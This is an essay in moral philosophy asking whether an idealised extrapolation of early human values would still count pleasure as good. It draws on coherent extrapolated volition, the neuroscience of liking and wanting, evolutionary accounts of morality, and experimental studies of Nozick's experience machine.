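# Would an idealised extrapolation of early human values still count pleasure and happiness as good?

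## What exactly is being asked?

Some ethical theories explain value by what people care about. Because people sometimes want things out of ignorance, haste or spite, many defenders of these theories appeal instead to what someone would value with more information, better reasoning or longer reflection. Working out what that would be is called extrapolation, or idealisation, and the hypothetical person with these improvements is called the idealised self. The ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton take this approach. John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together, is closely related.

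Suppose we extrapolate from a starting psychology made up of the feelings, desires and moral dispositions of early humans, or the most basic of those that people still have. Most people today think that feeling joy is good and being in pain is bad. Would an idealised self developed from this starting psychology agree? That question combines several others, which can have different answers.

### The wrong box

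*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), gives a simple example of an extrapolation. Fred faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A follows his request without helping him.

Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and wanted box A only because he guessed the diamond was in it. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked box B. Only the last description is an extrapolation in the strict sense, because it describes what the real Fred would choose if one of his beliefs were changed.

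For Fred, the descriptions all point to the same box, so it hardly matters which one a helper uses, but the choice matters a good deal when the topic is pleasure. If Fred's disappointment is what makes box A the wrong box, then the standard already includes the assumption that contentment is worth having, and an extrapolation built on that standard would almost certainly approve of contentment. A fair test has to be about what the improved person would choose or value, without assuming that they must also end up happier.

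The box case is also unusually easy. Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside, so the result is what Yudkowsky calls a short distance from his present self. At a medium distance, Fred would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, he would find it "blankly incomprehensible". To illustrate how great the distance can be, Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who is asked how to program a benevolent AI. This Fred would need new skills, years of schooling and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. He would probably write different programs depending on how that education went. Even so, some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never heard of either.

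Extrapolating from early humans to a fully informed thinker is much more like schooling this second Fred than like looking into a box. So the confidence people rightly have about box B does not extend to the extrapolation.

An extrapolation can remove a feeling as well as an error of fact, if the person disowns the feeling. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred plans to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan. Part of the question is whether anyone would come to disown enjoyment in the same way.

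### Extrapolation is not a forecast

Extrapolating a person's values means predicting what that person would value if these improvements happened and nothing else interfered. *Axiological Futurism*, by the philosopher Danaher, distinguishes how values are likely to change from how they should change, and extrapolation doesn't quite fit either inquiry. Over the next thousand years, human values might shift because of conquest, advertising or contaminated water. An extrapolation has to exclude such influences, although a forecast would have to include them.

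A correspondent once asked Yudkowsky whether his method treats the values of past and present humans as data and extends the trend. He described something else: a detailed model of each individual mind, to which one applies upgrades. Insert new knowledge. Have the person sit down and think for a year. See what that person's opinion would be after fifty more years of growing up. (The essay's larger purpose was coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a proposal that an advanced AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.)

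Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work, uses a hypothetical pill to distinguish what a person thinks is right from what is right. Suppose the pill would make a person think it right to murder twelve-year-olds. It would be absurd to call the pill harmless on the grounds that the murders would be right once the person had taken it, because the pill changes only what the person thinks is right. The entry therefore says that an extrapolation should include arguments the person would endorse as valid and exclude influences that merely change minds. Its extreme example of such an influence is a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the viewer's brain.

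Drift is a change of values that people neither asked for nor would endorse from their original standpoint. Any extrapolation needs a way to tell drift from improvement, which is easy when a pill changes someone's values and much harder when fifty years of growing up do. Because values can drift, even a reliable forecast that everyone in the year 3000 will despise pleasure, or that everyone will seek it, would not show whether an idealised self would value it. The history of moral change can still serve as evidence of how people respond to facts and arguments, provided we can set aside the changes that had other causes.

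### Early, or basic?

"Primitive" is the obvious word for the starting psychology, but European writers used it for centuries to rank living peoples beneath themselves. The question requires no such ranking, and people who live by foraging today have as much history behind them as anyone else.

Apart from that misuse, "primitive" has two senses. A primitive attitude may be one that humans had early in their history, or it may be a basic one, which does not derive from other attitudes. Fred's wish for box A is not basic, since it derives from his wish for the diamond and his belief about where the diamond is. His wish for the diamond may derive from another, perhaps a wish to impress his neighbours, but the chain presumably ends in a basic attitude.

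An attitude can fit one of these senses without fitting the other. An early human's dread of a certain pool might be very old and yet derive from a belief about the spirit living in it. A baby's delight in something sweet this morning may be as basic as attitudes get, though it is only a few hours old.

Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure is basic, partly because they disagree about what it is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* explains, Fred Feldman holds that being pleased about something is a favouring attitude that can't be analysed into attitudes of other kinds. Chris Heathwood analyses a sensory pleasure as a sensation that a person has while believing that she has it and desiring to have it, which makes desire more basic than pleasure. This dispute is about what pleasure consists in, and settling it would not tell us what people felt in the Pleistocene.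 Even if an attitude can't be analysed into other attitudes, they can still cause it. For example, a person's pleasure at hearing that he owns a diamond depends on what he believes about diamonds.

The senses should be kept apart because improvements affect them differently. Fred stops wanting box A when he learns the truth, because his wish depended on a false belief. If delight in honey doesn't depend on any belief, better information won't remove it, though it might change the opinion that honey is worth enjoying.

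### Honey, a stranger, and everything else

A hedonic state is an experience that feels good or bad, such as contentment or pain. Judging that state to be valuable is a further step. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by claiming that pleasure and pain both determine what people will do and point out what they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism separates these two claims. Psychological hedonism is the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people. Ethical hedonism is a claim about worth, and "hedonism" refers to this kind from now on.

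Someone might seek honey every day and have no view about whether enjoying it is good. An ascetic might thoroughly enjoy honey and still consider the enjoyment worthless. So an idealised self could keep the full human capacity for joy after extrapolation and yet not count joy as good.

The judgement itself comes in different strengths:

1. My pleasure is good for me.
2. Anyone's pleasure is good.
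3. Only pleasure is good.

Suppose a woman eats honey from a bees' nest, enjoys it, and thinks her day is better for it. She is judging what is good *for* her, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as how well a life is going for the person living it. She then sees a stranger across the river enjoying honey. If she thinks his enjoyment is good even though she gains nothing from it, she has gone beyond her own welfare and accepted that anyone's pleasure is good. If she also thinks that nothing else, such as her courage, her children's honesty or the truth of her beliefs, matters for its own sake, she is a hedonist.

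Suppose she holds all three opinions when the extrapolation begins. She then learns that the stranger, whom she took for a distant cousin, is not related to her. If she cared about his enjoyment only because she thought they were kin, she stops caring about it, just as Fred loses his wish for box A. Later, with more time to think, she notices that she would want her mother's grave left alone even if no one ever felt anything about it either way, so she gives up hedonism. Throughout, she has had no reason to doubt that honey makes her own day better. The extrapolation has kept her judgement that her pleasure is good for her and removed the other two opinions.

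Reflection might instead widen her concern to include strangers who are not related to her. The example shows only that "pleasure keeps its value" could be true of one judgement and false of another.

The philosopher G. E. Moore would have objected to the way the list begins. He argued in 1903 that "good for me" makes no sense as a separate notion. When someone calls pleasure good for her, she can mean only that the pleasure she gets is good, or that her getting it is good, and in both cases "good" means simply good. If he is right, the woman who counts her own enjoyment as good for her has called it good outright, and it becomes harder for her to explain why the stranger's should be any different. Moore intended this result, since his target was egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being replies that the argument assumes its own conclusion, that plain "good" is the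 only notion evaluation needs. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, and Eden Lin answered it in 2025. Ordinary speech does separate the two notions. The encyclopedia's *Value Theory* entry puts "It is good that you came" and "It is good for him to talk to her" in different classes of claim, and "Pleasure is good", which calls a kind of stuff good, in a third.

Hedonism, too, can be a stronger claim than it looks. Many self-described hedonists mean only that a person's well-being consists in the balance of her pleasure over her pain. That leaves room for beauty or justice to matter without being good for anyone. The claim that only pleasure is good also requires welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value. An idealised self might accept hedonism about well-being but reject welfarism. It might also reject both, perhaps after considering the experience machine, an imagined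 device that supplies whatever experiences its user likes.

Each judgement about pleasure has a counterpart about pain: my pain is bad for me, anyone's pain is bad, only pain is bad. We should assess these separately, because an idealised self could stop caring about pleasure and still want everyone's pain to end.

### The possible results

Extrapolating any one of these judgements could have several outcomes, illustrated below using the woman with the honey.

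- She keeps the value. Her idealised self still counts enjoyment as good for its own sake.
- She keeps it under conditions. Enjoyment counts if, say, it does not come from someone else's suffering or depend on a delusion.
- She keeps it, and other things outweigh it. Her idealised self regularly gives up enjoyment for knowledge or duty. When nothing else is at stake, it still prefers the world with the honey.
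- She drops it. Even when nothing else is at stake, her idealised self does not care whether anyone enjoys anything.
- She replaces it with something that she could not, as she is now, understand.

An idealised self that valued pleasure but always found it outweighed could make the same choices for a lifetime as one that no longer valued it. Its choices would therefore be poor evidence unless some were between options that differed only in pleasure. An idealised self might also still count pleasure as good, but for a different reason. Someone who thinks pleasure is good because it is pleasant might, after extrapolation, think it is good only because it fulfils human nature.

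Replacement is the hardest result to judge for someone who still holds the original values. Yudkowsky imagines far-future selves who very probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one now could follow. He provisionally suggests that this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. With pleasure, the uncertainty is about what replaces it, since the woman already understands why she likes pleasure but cannot tell whether its incomprehensible successor is an improvement on joy or simply the loss of it.

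There may also be no single answer to what she would value, if small differences in the order of her education would lead her to different conclusions. Yudkowsky allows for this with humanity as a whole, listing "nothing" among the possible answers to what it wants.

The significance of this result depends on the role a theory gives the idealised self. Some philosophers treat the idealised self as a good guide to values that exist independently of it. If it didn't value pleasure, they could suspect that it was mistaken. Other theories *define* value by the idealised self's attitudes, so there is no independent fact to check those attitudes against. On such a theory, if the woman's idealised self no longer values pleasure, then pleasure has no value relative to her and never had any. She was as wrong about the honey as Fred was about box A. Defenders of the theory can accept that, decide that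 they specified the improvements badly, or give up the theory. Which of these is reasonable depends on how much authority an idealised self has over the person it came from.

The theory in Arbital's entry starts from what people value now, including a list by the philosopher William Frankena on which "pleasures and satisfactions of all or certain kinds" appear near the top. According to the entry, people might be mistaken about some of the items, but not so badly that paperclips turn out to be the only good. The theory is meant to leave ordinary morality intact, so that people go on valuing much what they valued before. Dropping pleasure would not be as bad as valuing only paperclips, but it would fit poorly with that aim.

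The same entry ties what is right to the extrapolation of a particular person at a particular moment. On such a theory, a finding about an early human establishes what is valuable relative to that human. It applies to people alive now only to the extent that they share her starting psychology or would arrive at the same values from a different one.

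## What did early humans feel, want and judge?

Bones and stone tools show what people ate 100,000 years ago, but not whether they enjoyed it, let alone whether they thought enjoyment was good. Researchers reconstruct their feelings mainly by comparing the brains and behaviour of living animals and people. To reconstruct their moral opinions, researchers rely on evidence from living societies and children, which is less reliable.

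### Sugar on the tongue

On the day it is born, a baby given a little sugar water relaxes its face and licks its lips, and a baby given something bitter looks disgusted. Apes and monkeys react similarly. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick the sides of their mouths when they taste sugar, and they gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, treat these reactions as homologous, meaning that the species inherited them from a common ancestor. The reactions are more than reflexes, because hunger, fullness and learned aversions all change them even when the taste stays the same.

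*The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, a 2025 review, reports that infants up to six months old show only three to five percent more "liking" expressions for sugar water than for plain water. But it also reports that sugar activates the body's own opioids so well that clinicians give it to babies to dull the pain of injections.

Berridge and Kringelbach's central distinction is between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the motivation to get it. The two usually go together, so it takes an intervention in the brain to separate them. When experimenters destroy the main dopamine pathway in a rat's reward system, the rat still makes the same contented faces at sugar. Dopamine contributes the motivation, and blocking it makes animals seek food less. Opioids injected into a "hotspot" of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, at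 least double the liking reactions to sugar. Further back in the same region, an opioid injection cuts those reactions to half their normal level but raises the rat's motivation to eat by as much as an injection in the hotspot does, so the rat eats more of something it seems to enjoy less.

Researchers are still finding these hotspots. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, tried three drugs in a neighbouring region of the rat brain. All three increased liking reactions at sites towards the front and middle, but none did at sites further to the side. Even in the hotspot, the drugs produced no contented faces before the sugar arrived, so they amplified the rats' pleasure in a taste rather than causing pleasure by themselves.

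The easiest thing to learn about early humans is what they pursued. If archaeologists found that a band had risked bee stings and long climbs for honey, they would have good evidence that its members wanted honey but only indirect evidence that they enjoyed it. An extrapolation based only on what early humans pursued could miss pleasure, or mistake craving for it.

The case that early humans liked things doesn't depend on their pursuits, though, and few claims about prehistoric psychology are as secure. The last common ancestor of rats and humans lived tens of millions of years before the first humans. If both lines inherited the liking reaction from it, every human population since has had the reaction too, unless our ancestors lost it and later regained it.

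However, this claim is about reactions, not feelings. Berridge and Kringelbach put 'liking' in quotation marks when they mean the measurable reaction, because people sometimes show it without feeling any pleasure, for instance when an image flashes by too quickly to notice. They think the reactions probably evolved first and conscious pleasure followed in some species as the brain grew more elaborate. Nobody knows when that happened. We would need a special reason to deny that honey felt good to humans who already had bodies and brains like ours. The case that it felt good to much earlier ancestors is weaker.

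The pleasure of tasting sugar is also very different from joy. Brain imaging gives some evidence that the two are related, since food, sex, music and the company of loved ones activate strikingly similar regions. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that these pleasures share a "common currency". But they warn that imaging is coarse, and that a pleasure may activate a region that doesn't produce it.

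### The bitter berry

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains why animals would have such feelings with the example of an animal that bites into a bitter berry and spits it out. The berry may be poisonous. Without a sense of taste, natural selection would still act against eating it, but only by killing the animals that swallow it. The bitter taste makes the animal spit the berry out before swallowing. Heylighen calls a mechanism that stands in for natural selection in this way a "vicarious selector", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell.

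Stand-ins can lead to mistakes, since some sweet fruit, for example, is poisonous. Selection removes animals that systematically make such mistakes, and evolution has added further selectors to correct the cruder ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can picture what thorns do will avoid the bush before it gets hurt. On this account, learned associations, beliefs and social norms are later layers in the same hierarchy of selectors.

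Heylighen insists that the layers never add up to a single score. Many partly independent mechanisms each assess their own aspect of the situation, and humans have to resolve conflicts between them through something like an inner discussion. If he is right, early humans were not hedonists in practice, because hunger, fear, attachment and curiosity each motivated them separately, without an overall goal of pleasure. This is in slight tension with the idea of a common currency for pleasure, although overlapping brain regions could serve several purposes without producing a single score.

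Heylighen defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, and finds a primitive version in a cell's membrane, which lets food in and keeps toxins out. Early humans certainly had values in that sense, but so does a bacterium that swims away from poison, and the bacterium doesn't judge whether its life is going well. The theory explains well why experiences feel good or bad, but it doesn't show that early humans had judged the good ones to be worth having.

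Nor does it show that early humans valued pleasure only as a means to survival. Survival explains why the taste evolved. The woman who spits out a berry is getting rid of something horrible, and she need not have survival or her descendants in mind at all. (Whether such an origin should make us doubt that pleasure is really good is the business of debunking arguments, a separate matter.)

### Bullies and partners

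In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm tried to explain why most of the mobile foragers whom ethnographers have described have no strong leaders and share large game around the camp, while chimpanzees, gorillas and the subjects of kings live in dominance hierarchies. He thought that foragers have the same urge to dominate as everyone else, but that the rest of the group unites against anyone who acts on it. People start with gossip and mockery. If the offender persists, they ignore his orders, shun him or drive him out, and in extreme cases they kill him. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a successful hunter's companions complain about how scrawny his animal is, to keep him from becoming arrogant.

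In *Moral Origins* (2012), Boehm added that people who could restrain themselves escaped such punishment and left more descendants, and that over many generations this produced the human conscience. On this view, an extrapolation starts from conflicting motives: a wish to dominate, resentment of anyone else who does, and a conscience that restrains the wish. Early humans would also have had reason to condemn some enjoyments, such as a bully's pleasure in pushing others around or a cheat's in eating more than his share. That would favour counting enjoyment as good only under certain conditions.

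In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with chimpanzees, proposes that morality grew out of cooperation in two steps. The first came some 400,000 years ago, when early humans could no longer feed themselves without working together. Because they needed their partners, they had a stake in how those partners fared. Partners formed joint goals, came to expect certain things of each other, and avoided people who took more than their share. The second step began roughly 150,000 years ago, as groups grew and competed. People now had to coordinate with group members they hardly knew, and they did so through shared customs. Someone whose partner let them down could now object that the partner had broken the group's standards, which seemed to hold for everyone in the group whatever the two partners thought.

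In experiments on sharing, three-year-olds who had pulled ropes together to get marbles divided them equally more often than children who got marbles without working together. Collaboration made no such difference in chimpanzees. These results support a link between working together and fairness in humans, but they don't show when it arose, and adults have already told three-year-olds to share.

In Tomasello's sequence, concern for others begins with kin and friends, then extends to partners and finally to the group. After both steps, it still doesn't cover a stranger from another group, such as the one across the river. The concern in both steps is for how another person fares, which includes being fed, safe and fairly treated. The theory doesn't require anyone to care whether that person is enjoying himself.

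### Blame and praise in living societies

Boehm and Tomasello both describe dispositions they think humans share. Two large comparisons of moral judgement support different conclusions about how far it is shared.

Most people in industrial societies think it matters whether someone did harm on purpose. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere think so. They used one standardised method in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders and gardeners, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. Participants judged characters in short stories about wrongs such as battery, theft and the poisoning of a well. The researchers found that the weight people gave to intentions varied substantially between societies, and that in some cases intentions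 made no difference at all. They concluded that the pattern in industrial societies may reflect norms that evolved culturally and fairly recently.

The review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reports that Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidental harms more severely than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. When experimenters prompted people to focus on a character's thoughts, the islanders' judgements shifted most, which suggests that they don't usually dwell on thoughts when they assign blame. The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the larger study in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, arguing that both its theory and its methods had serious weaknesses. Still, if societies differ this much in the weight they give even to the difference between an accident and an attack, we can't safely assume that other judgements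 which seem obvious today, including those about pleasure, seemed obvious to early humans.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, found much more agreement. They regard morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They then searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about these behaviours, and report that the judgements were uniformly positive. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and equally often in every region of the world.

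The two findings are compatible, because people can agree that they should help their kin and disagree about how to treat someone who causes harm by accident. Both findings have limits as evidence about early humans. Curry and colleagues used records written by ethnographers, and finding no disapproval in a record is weaker evidence than asking people directly. Their list of seven includes deference to superiors, although the foragers Boehm describes work hard to prevent anyone from becoming a superior.

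Curry and colleagues' list doesn't include enjoyment. They were looking for rules of cooperation, and people don't need a rule to make them eat honey, so the omission doesn't show that any of the 60 societies thought pleasure worthless. But it does mean that one of the best surveys of shared morality provides almost no evidence on whether pleasure is good, and even less on whether a stranger's pleasure is.

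*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* also offers indirect evidence about how early humans regarded strangers. It compared adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies. People tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities had approved of it. Someone who is less troubled by an injury to a distant stranger is unlikely to care much about that stranger's enjoyment.

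### Are our ancestors just us in furs?

All of this assumes that living people can serve as models for early humans. With foragers, the conclusions depend heavily on which group one chooses. *Your Book Review*, an essay on David Graeber and David Wengrow's *The Dawn of Everything*, observes that followers of Hobbes might prefer the warlike Yanomami as a model, while followers of Rousseau might prefer the Hadza or the !Kung. Graeber and Wengrow reject both pictures and argue that prehistoric societies ranged from extreme equality to slavery. If they are right, Boehm's watchful egalitarians were at most one kind of early human among several.

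The philosopher Jan Sleutels makes a more general objection in *The Flintstones Fallacy* (2013). The title refers to the cartoon family who live in the Stone Age but have the minds of 1960s suburbanites. Sleutels thinks psychologists also give early humans modern minds whenever they describe them in the everyday vocabulary of beliefs, motives and feelings. Some of what that vocabulary describes may be recent, and we have no way of telling which parts.

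Biology doesn't solve the problem, he argues, because an ancient brain may have run quite different "software", and the neocortex reorganises itself in response to culture. Attributing only the minimum mental abilities that a behaviour requires doesn't help either, because we judge what it requires from a modern point of view. The cave paintings at Chauvet and Lascaux seemed to require a fully modern, symbolic mind until the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compared them with the drawings of Nadia, an autistic girl with almost no language. She drew in a very similar style between the ages of three and six, and her drawing got worse once she learned some words.

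The philosopher Ned Block saw no reason to take seriously the idea that people biologically like us once lacked conscious access to their own thoughts. Sleutels admits he shares this intuition but doesn't trust it, because it comes from modern psychology and already misleads us about infants and people with brain damage.

A better reply, at least for pleasure, starts from Sleutels's concession that basic capacities are largely immune to the fallacy if neuroscientists can identify their mechanisms directly in humans and other animals. His examples are early vision and the coordination of movement, but liking meets the same test. Experimenters measure it in rats from tongue movements, without relying on claims about what a rat believes. Liking also depends surprisingly little on the neocortex, the part of the brain that Sleutels thinks culture reshapes most. Berridge and Kringelbach describe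 lobotomy patients who kept most of their hedonic feelings, as far as anyone could tell, and a six-year-old boy born with virtually no cortex who "smiled when spoken to and giggled when played with". The boy's laughter doesn't prove that he felt joy, but it makes it hard to believe that cultures invented enjoyment in the last few thousand years.

Sleutels also claims more than his arguments support. If we can't sort mental traits into ancient and modern, we should be unsure about early minds. He concludes instead that we should presume they were substantially different until someone proves otherwise.

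The reply defends the claim that early humans could feel pleasure, but their opinions about pleasure may still have differed from ours. Sleutels warns that a shared mechanism may play a different part in the life of a different creature, and what people make of their own enjoyment could easily vary in this way. The historian McMahon (2018), in *From the Paleolithic to the Present*, traces three revolutions in the history of happiness, the first of them brought on by farming. According to Biswas-Diener (2018), in *Were cavemen (and women) happy?*, McMahon thinks that human psychology has changed over the past ten millennia or so. One piece of evidence is that the English word "happiness" originally had to do with good luck, which people didn't control. English is far too young to show what anyone thought in the Palaeolithic, and a person can think a day good without thinking that she made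 it so. But the example shows how early humans could have lacked the idea that happiness is ours to pursue, even though that idea now seems inseparable from enjoyment.

### When there is enough to eat

Even if we knew exactly what early humans wanted, we might not know what they would want once they had it. In *Values Weren't Complex Once*, David Manheim argues that human values were simple as long as life was hard. People wanted food, sex and victory over their rivals, and they protected their relatives and friends. Now that food is plentiful in much of the world, people have elaborate preferences about flavours. Fighting over resources has become a contest for status, and sex, which birth control has separated from reproduction, has become a search for variety.

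Manheim thinks that a drive keeps pushing after it has achieved what it evolved for. Nothing is left to steer it by then, so noise largely determines its direction. A reader of his post compares this to a radio receiver that has locked on to a station but keeps adjusting back and forth around the right frequency. Manheim worries that people will find more to disagree about as they need less.

An idealised self with unlimited time to reflect is presumably not short of food, so the argument about abundance applies to the extrapolation. When honey is scarce, "she wanted honey" describes an early human well enough. Once honey is unlimited, the same description fits someone who wants subtler honey, someone who wants to be known for the best honey, and someone who has lost interest in honey and now wants to study astronomy.

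Manheim offers no evidence that ancestral values were simple, and the variety that Graeber and Wengrow describe is evidence against it. Some of his readers also doubted that only noise remains once basic needs are met. One reader thought that the desire for status makes up most of what remains, and that it is as old and universal as hunger. Manheim answered that chance still decides whether people compete at tennis or at video games. Another reader pointed out that we can ask hunter-gatherers, and that they still like happiness and meaning much as everyone else does. Manheim agreed that preferences guide our plans, but thought they leave the next priority badly underspecified.

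In terms of liking and wanting, his examples show that people come to pursue more kinds of things, not that they stop enjoying what they pursue. The gourmet and the lover of novelty seek different things, but both are still partly after pleasure. Status is a harder case, because someone can chase it for years and enjoy very little of it. So abundance leaves largely open which pleasures an idealised self would pursue, and perhaps whether it would put pleasure ahead of status. But it gives no particular reason to expect indifference to pleasure as such.

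The evidence for the dispositions that matter most to the extrapolation is very uneven. The ratings below concern whether humans with bodies and brains like ours had each disposition, not how strong it was.

| Disposition | Evidence | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking one's own pleasure | Strong | Rats, other primates and newborns share liking reactions, and wanting normally accompanies liking (Berridge and Kringelbach) |
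| Distress at kin's pain | Fairly strong, but indirect | Mammals care for their young, and societies in every region approve of helping kin (Curry and colleagues) |
| Concern for strangers' pleasure | Weak | Tomasello's account extends concern only as far as the group, and people condemn distant wrongs less (*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*) |
| A reflective belief that pleasure is good | Very weak | No direct evidence exists, and this is where the Flintstones fallacy is most tempting (Sleutels) |

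## What do people today judge valuable about experience?

We can't ask early humans whether they think pleasure is good, but we can ask people today. Their answers set the standard for the extrapolation, because we need to know how people value pleasure now to tell whether an idealised self still values it. The best-known surveys, which usually use a story about a machine that simulates experiences, test whether people think anything besides pleasure is good, rather than whether they think pleasure itself is good.

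### An offer from another galaxy

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine thought experiment in 1974 and revised it in 1989. In the later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints, friendly beings from another galaxy offer you a machine that can give you any experience you like. You can feel what it is like to write a great poem, or to love someone who loves you back. Once connected, you won't remember choosing the machine, so the knowledge that nothing is real can't spoil your experiences. Other people can have machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would connect for the rest of your life.

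Nozick was arguing against theories on which a person's well-being depends only on how her experiences feel from the inside. The most famous is hedonism about well-being, which implies that she would be better off in the machine because it supplies more of the only thing that counts. If she refuses for her own sake, she seems to value something the machine can't give her. Nozick suggested that we want to be a certain sort of person, a reason that *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* quotes at length. He wrote that "there's no way" someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind.

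A refusal would not show that pleasure is worthless. The offer is hard to refuse only for people who think pleasure is worth something, and their refusals count as evidence against hedonism because they give up a real good to keep another. An ascetic who cared nothing for pleasure would also refuse, but she would give up nothing she valued.

Most people could prefer reality without reality being good for them, which is a further problem for philosophers who want to know what is actually good. The encyclopedia treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: reality matters to so many people because it is valuable. That problem matters less here, because we only need to know what people judge valuable. But we do need to know that they are judging reality, and not just reacting to the idea of electrodes.

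### Waking up in the machine

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. Some of their reasons differed from Nozick's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to others. Nine percent thought that coming out of the machine every two years, a detail specific to the 1974 version, would be depressing, which is a good reason for a hedonist to refuse too.

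Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse Nozick's experience machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 he published a test that reversed the scenario. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your brain has been in an experience machine all along, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Someone who refuses Nozick's machine because she values reality should say yes.

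De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 students. When the man added that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 13 percent wanted to go back to it. When he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 percent did. When he told them nothing about their real life, 54 percent did.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13 percent figure as the result of the reversal without mentioning that the real life was in prison. People could prefer a pleasant illusion to prison without being biased. The Monaco result is more interesting because half of the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious, though that was only 12 of 24 people. Weijers also points out that De Brigard never asked his students Nozick's original question, so nobody knows how many of them would have refused to plug in.

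A preference for the familiar can't be the whole explanation either. If people only wanted to keep whatever life they had, De Brigard's students should have stayed in the machine about as often as Weijers's students stayed out of it. But just over half of those who knew nothing about their real life chose to leave the only life they remembered. De Brigard still defends his reading. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may be averse to risk, and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning there.

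### What is best for Boris?

Reversing the story doesn't remove status quo bias, since it makes the machine the status quo. Weijers therefore wrote a version in which neither option is the status quo. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life. Weijers asks what the best thing is for Boris to do for himself, leaving aside his family and everyone else.

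This time 55 percent chose the machine. (Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, puts the sample at 82, but Weijers's notes give 77, which fits the percentage better.) Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the change into steps. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story raised support for the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added another 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality added 12 more. Status quo bias is therefore real but only part of the explanation. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

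Rowland thought that even this was unfair to reality, because Boris has far more fun in the machine. Someone could think that contact with reality is good for him but that the extra fun outweighs it. Rowland's version makes the two lives equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life.

A hedonist would want to answer that the choice makes no difference, but the survey didn't offer that answer. Rowland replies that participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a better objection. Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it, just as one would accept a free lottery ticket. The 73 may therefore think that reality is worth having, but we don't know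 whether they would give up anything for it.

In the two Boris surveys, about 90 percent of people chose reality when the lives were equally happy, but only 45 percent did when the machine was much more enjoyable. The samples and some details differed, but the main change in the story was how much Boris enjoys himself. People therefore appear to give enjoyment a great deal of weight when they ask what is good for a stranger. The surveys came out of a dispute about whether people value anything besides pleasure, and this comparison is the closest these surveys come to showing that people value pleasure.

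The company of others also seems to be much of what people want from reality. The philosopher Basil Smith had objected that De Brigard's students might have stayed plugged in for the sake of their friends, since they would lose everyone they knew by unplugging. Weijers's 2018 surveys tested the importance of relationships directly. He told 140 American online workers that each machine serves only one person, so everyone they met inside would be simulated. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42 percent accepted a permanent place. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into separate machines. Reality would no longer contain these people, but the participant's machine would supply enhanced copies of them. In this group, 68 percent accepted.

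In the first of these surveys, people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, as were people interested in virtual reality. Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, which he calls "fishing", so these patterns may be due to chance.

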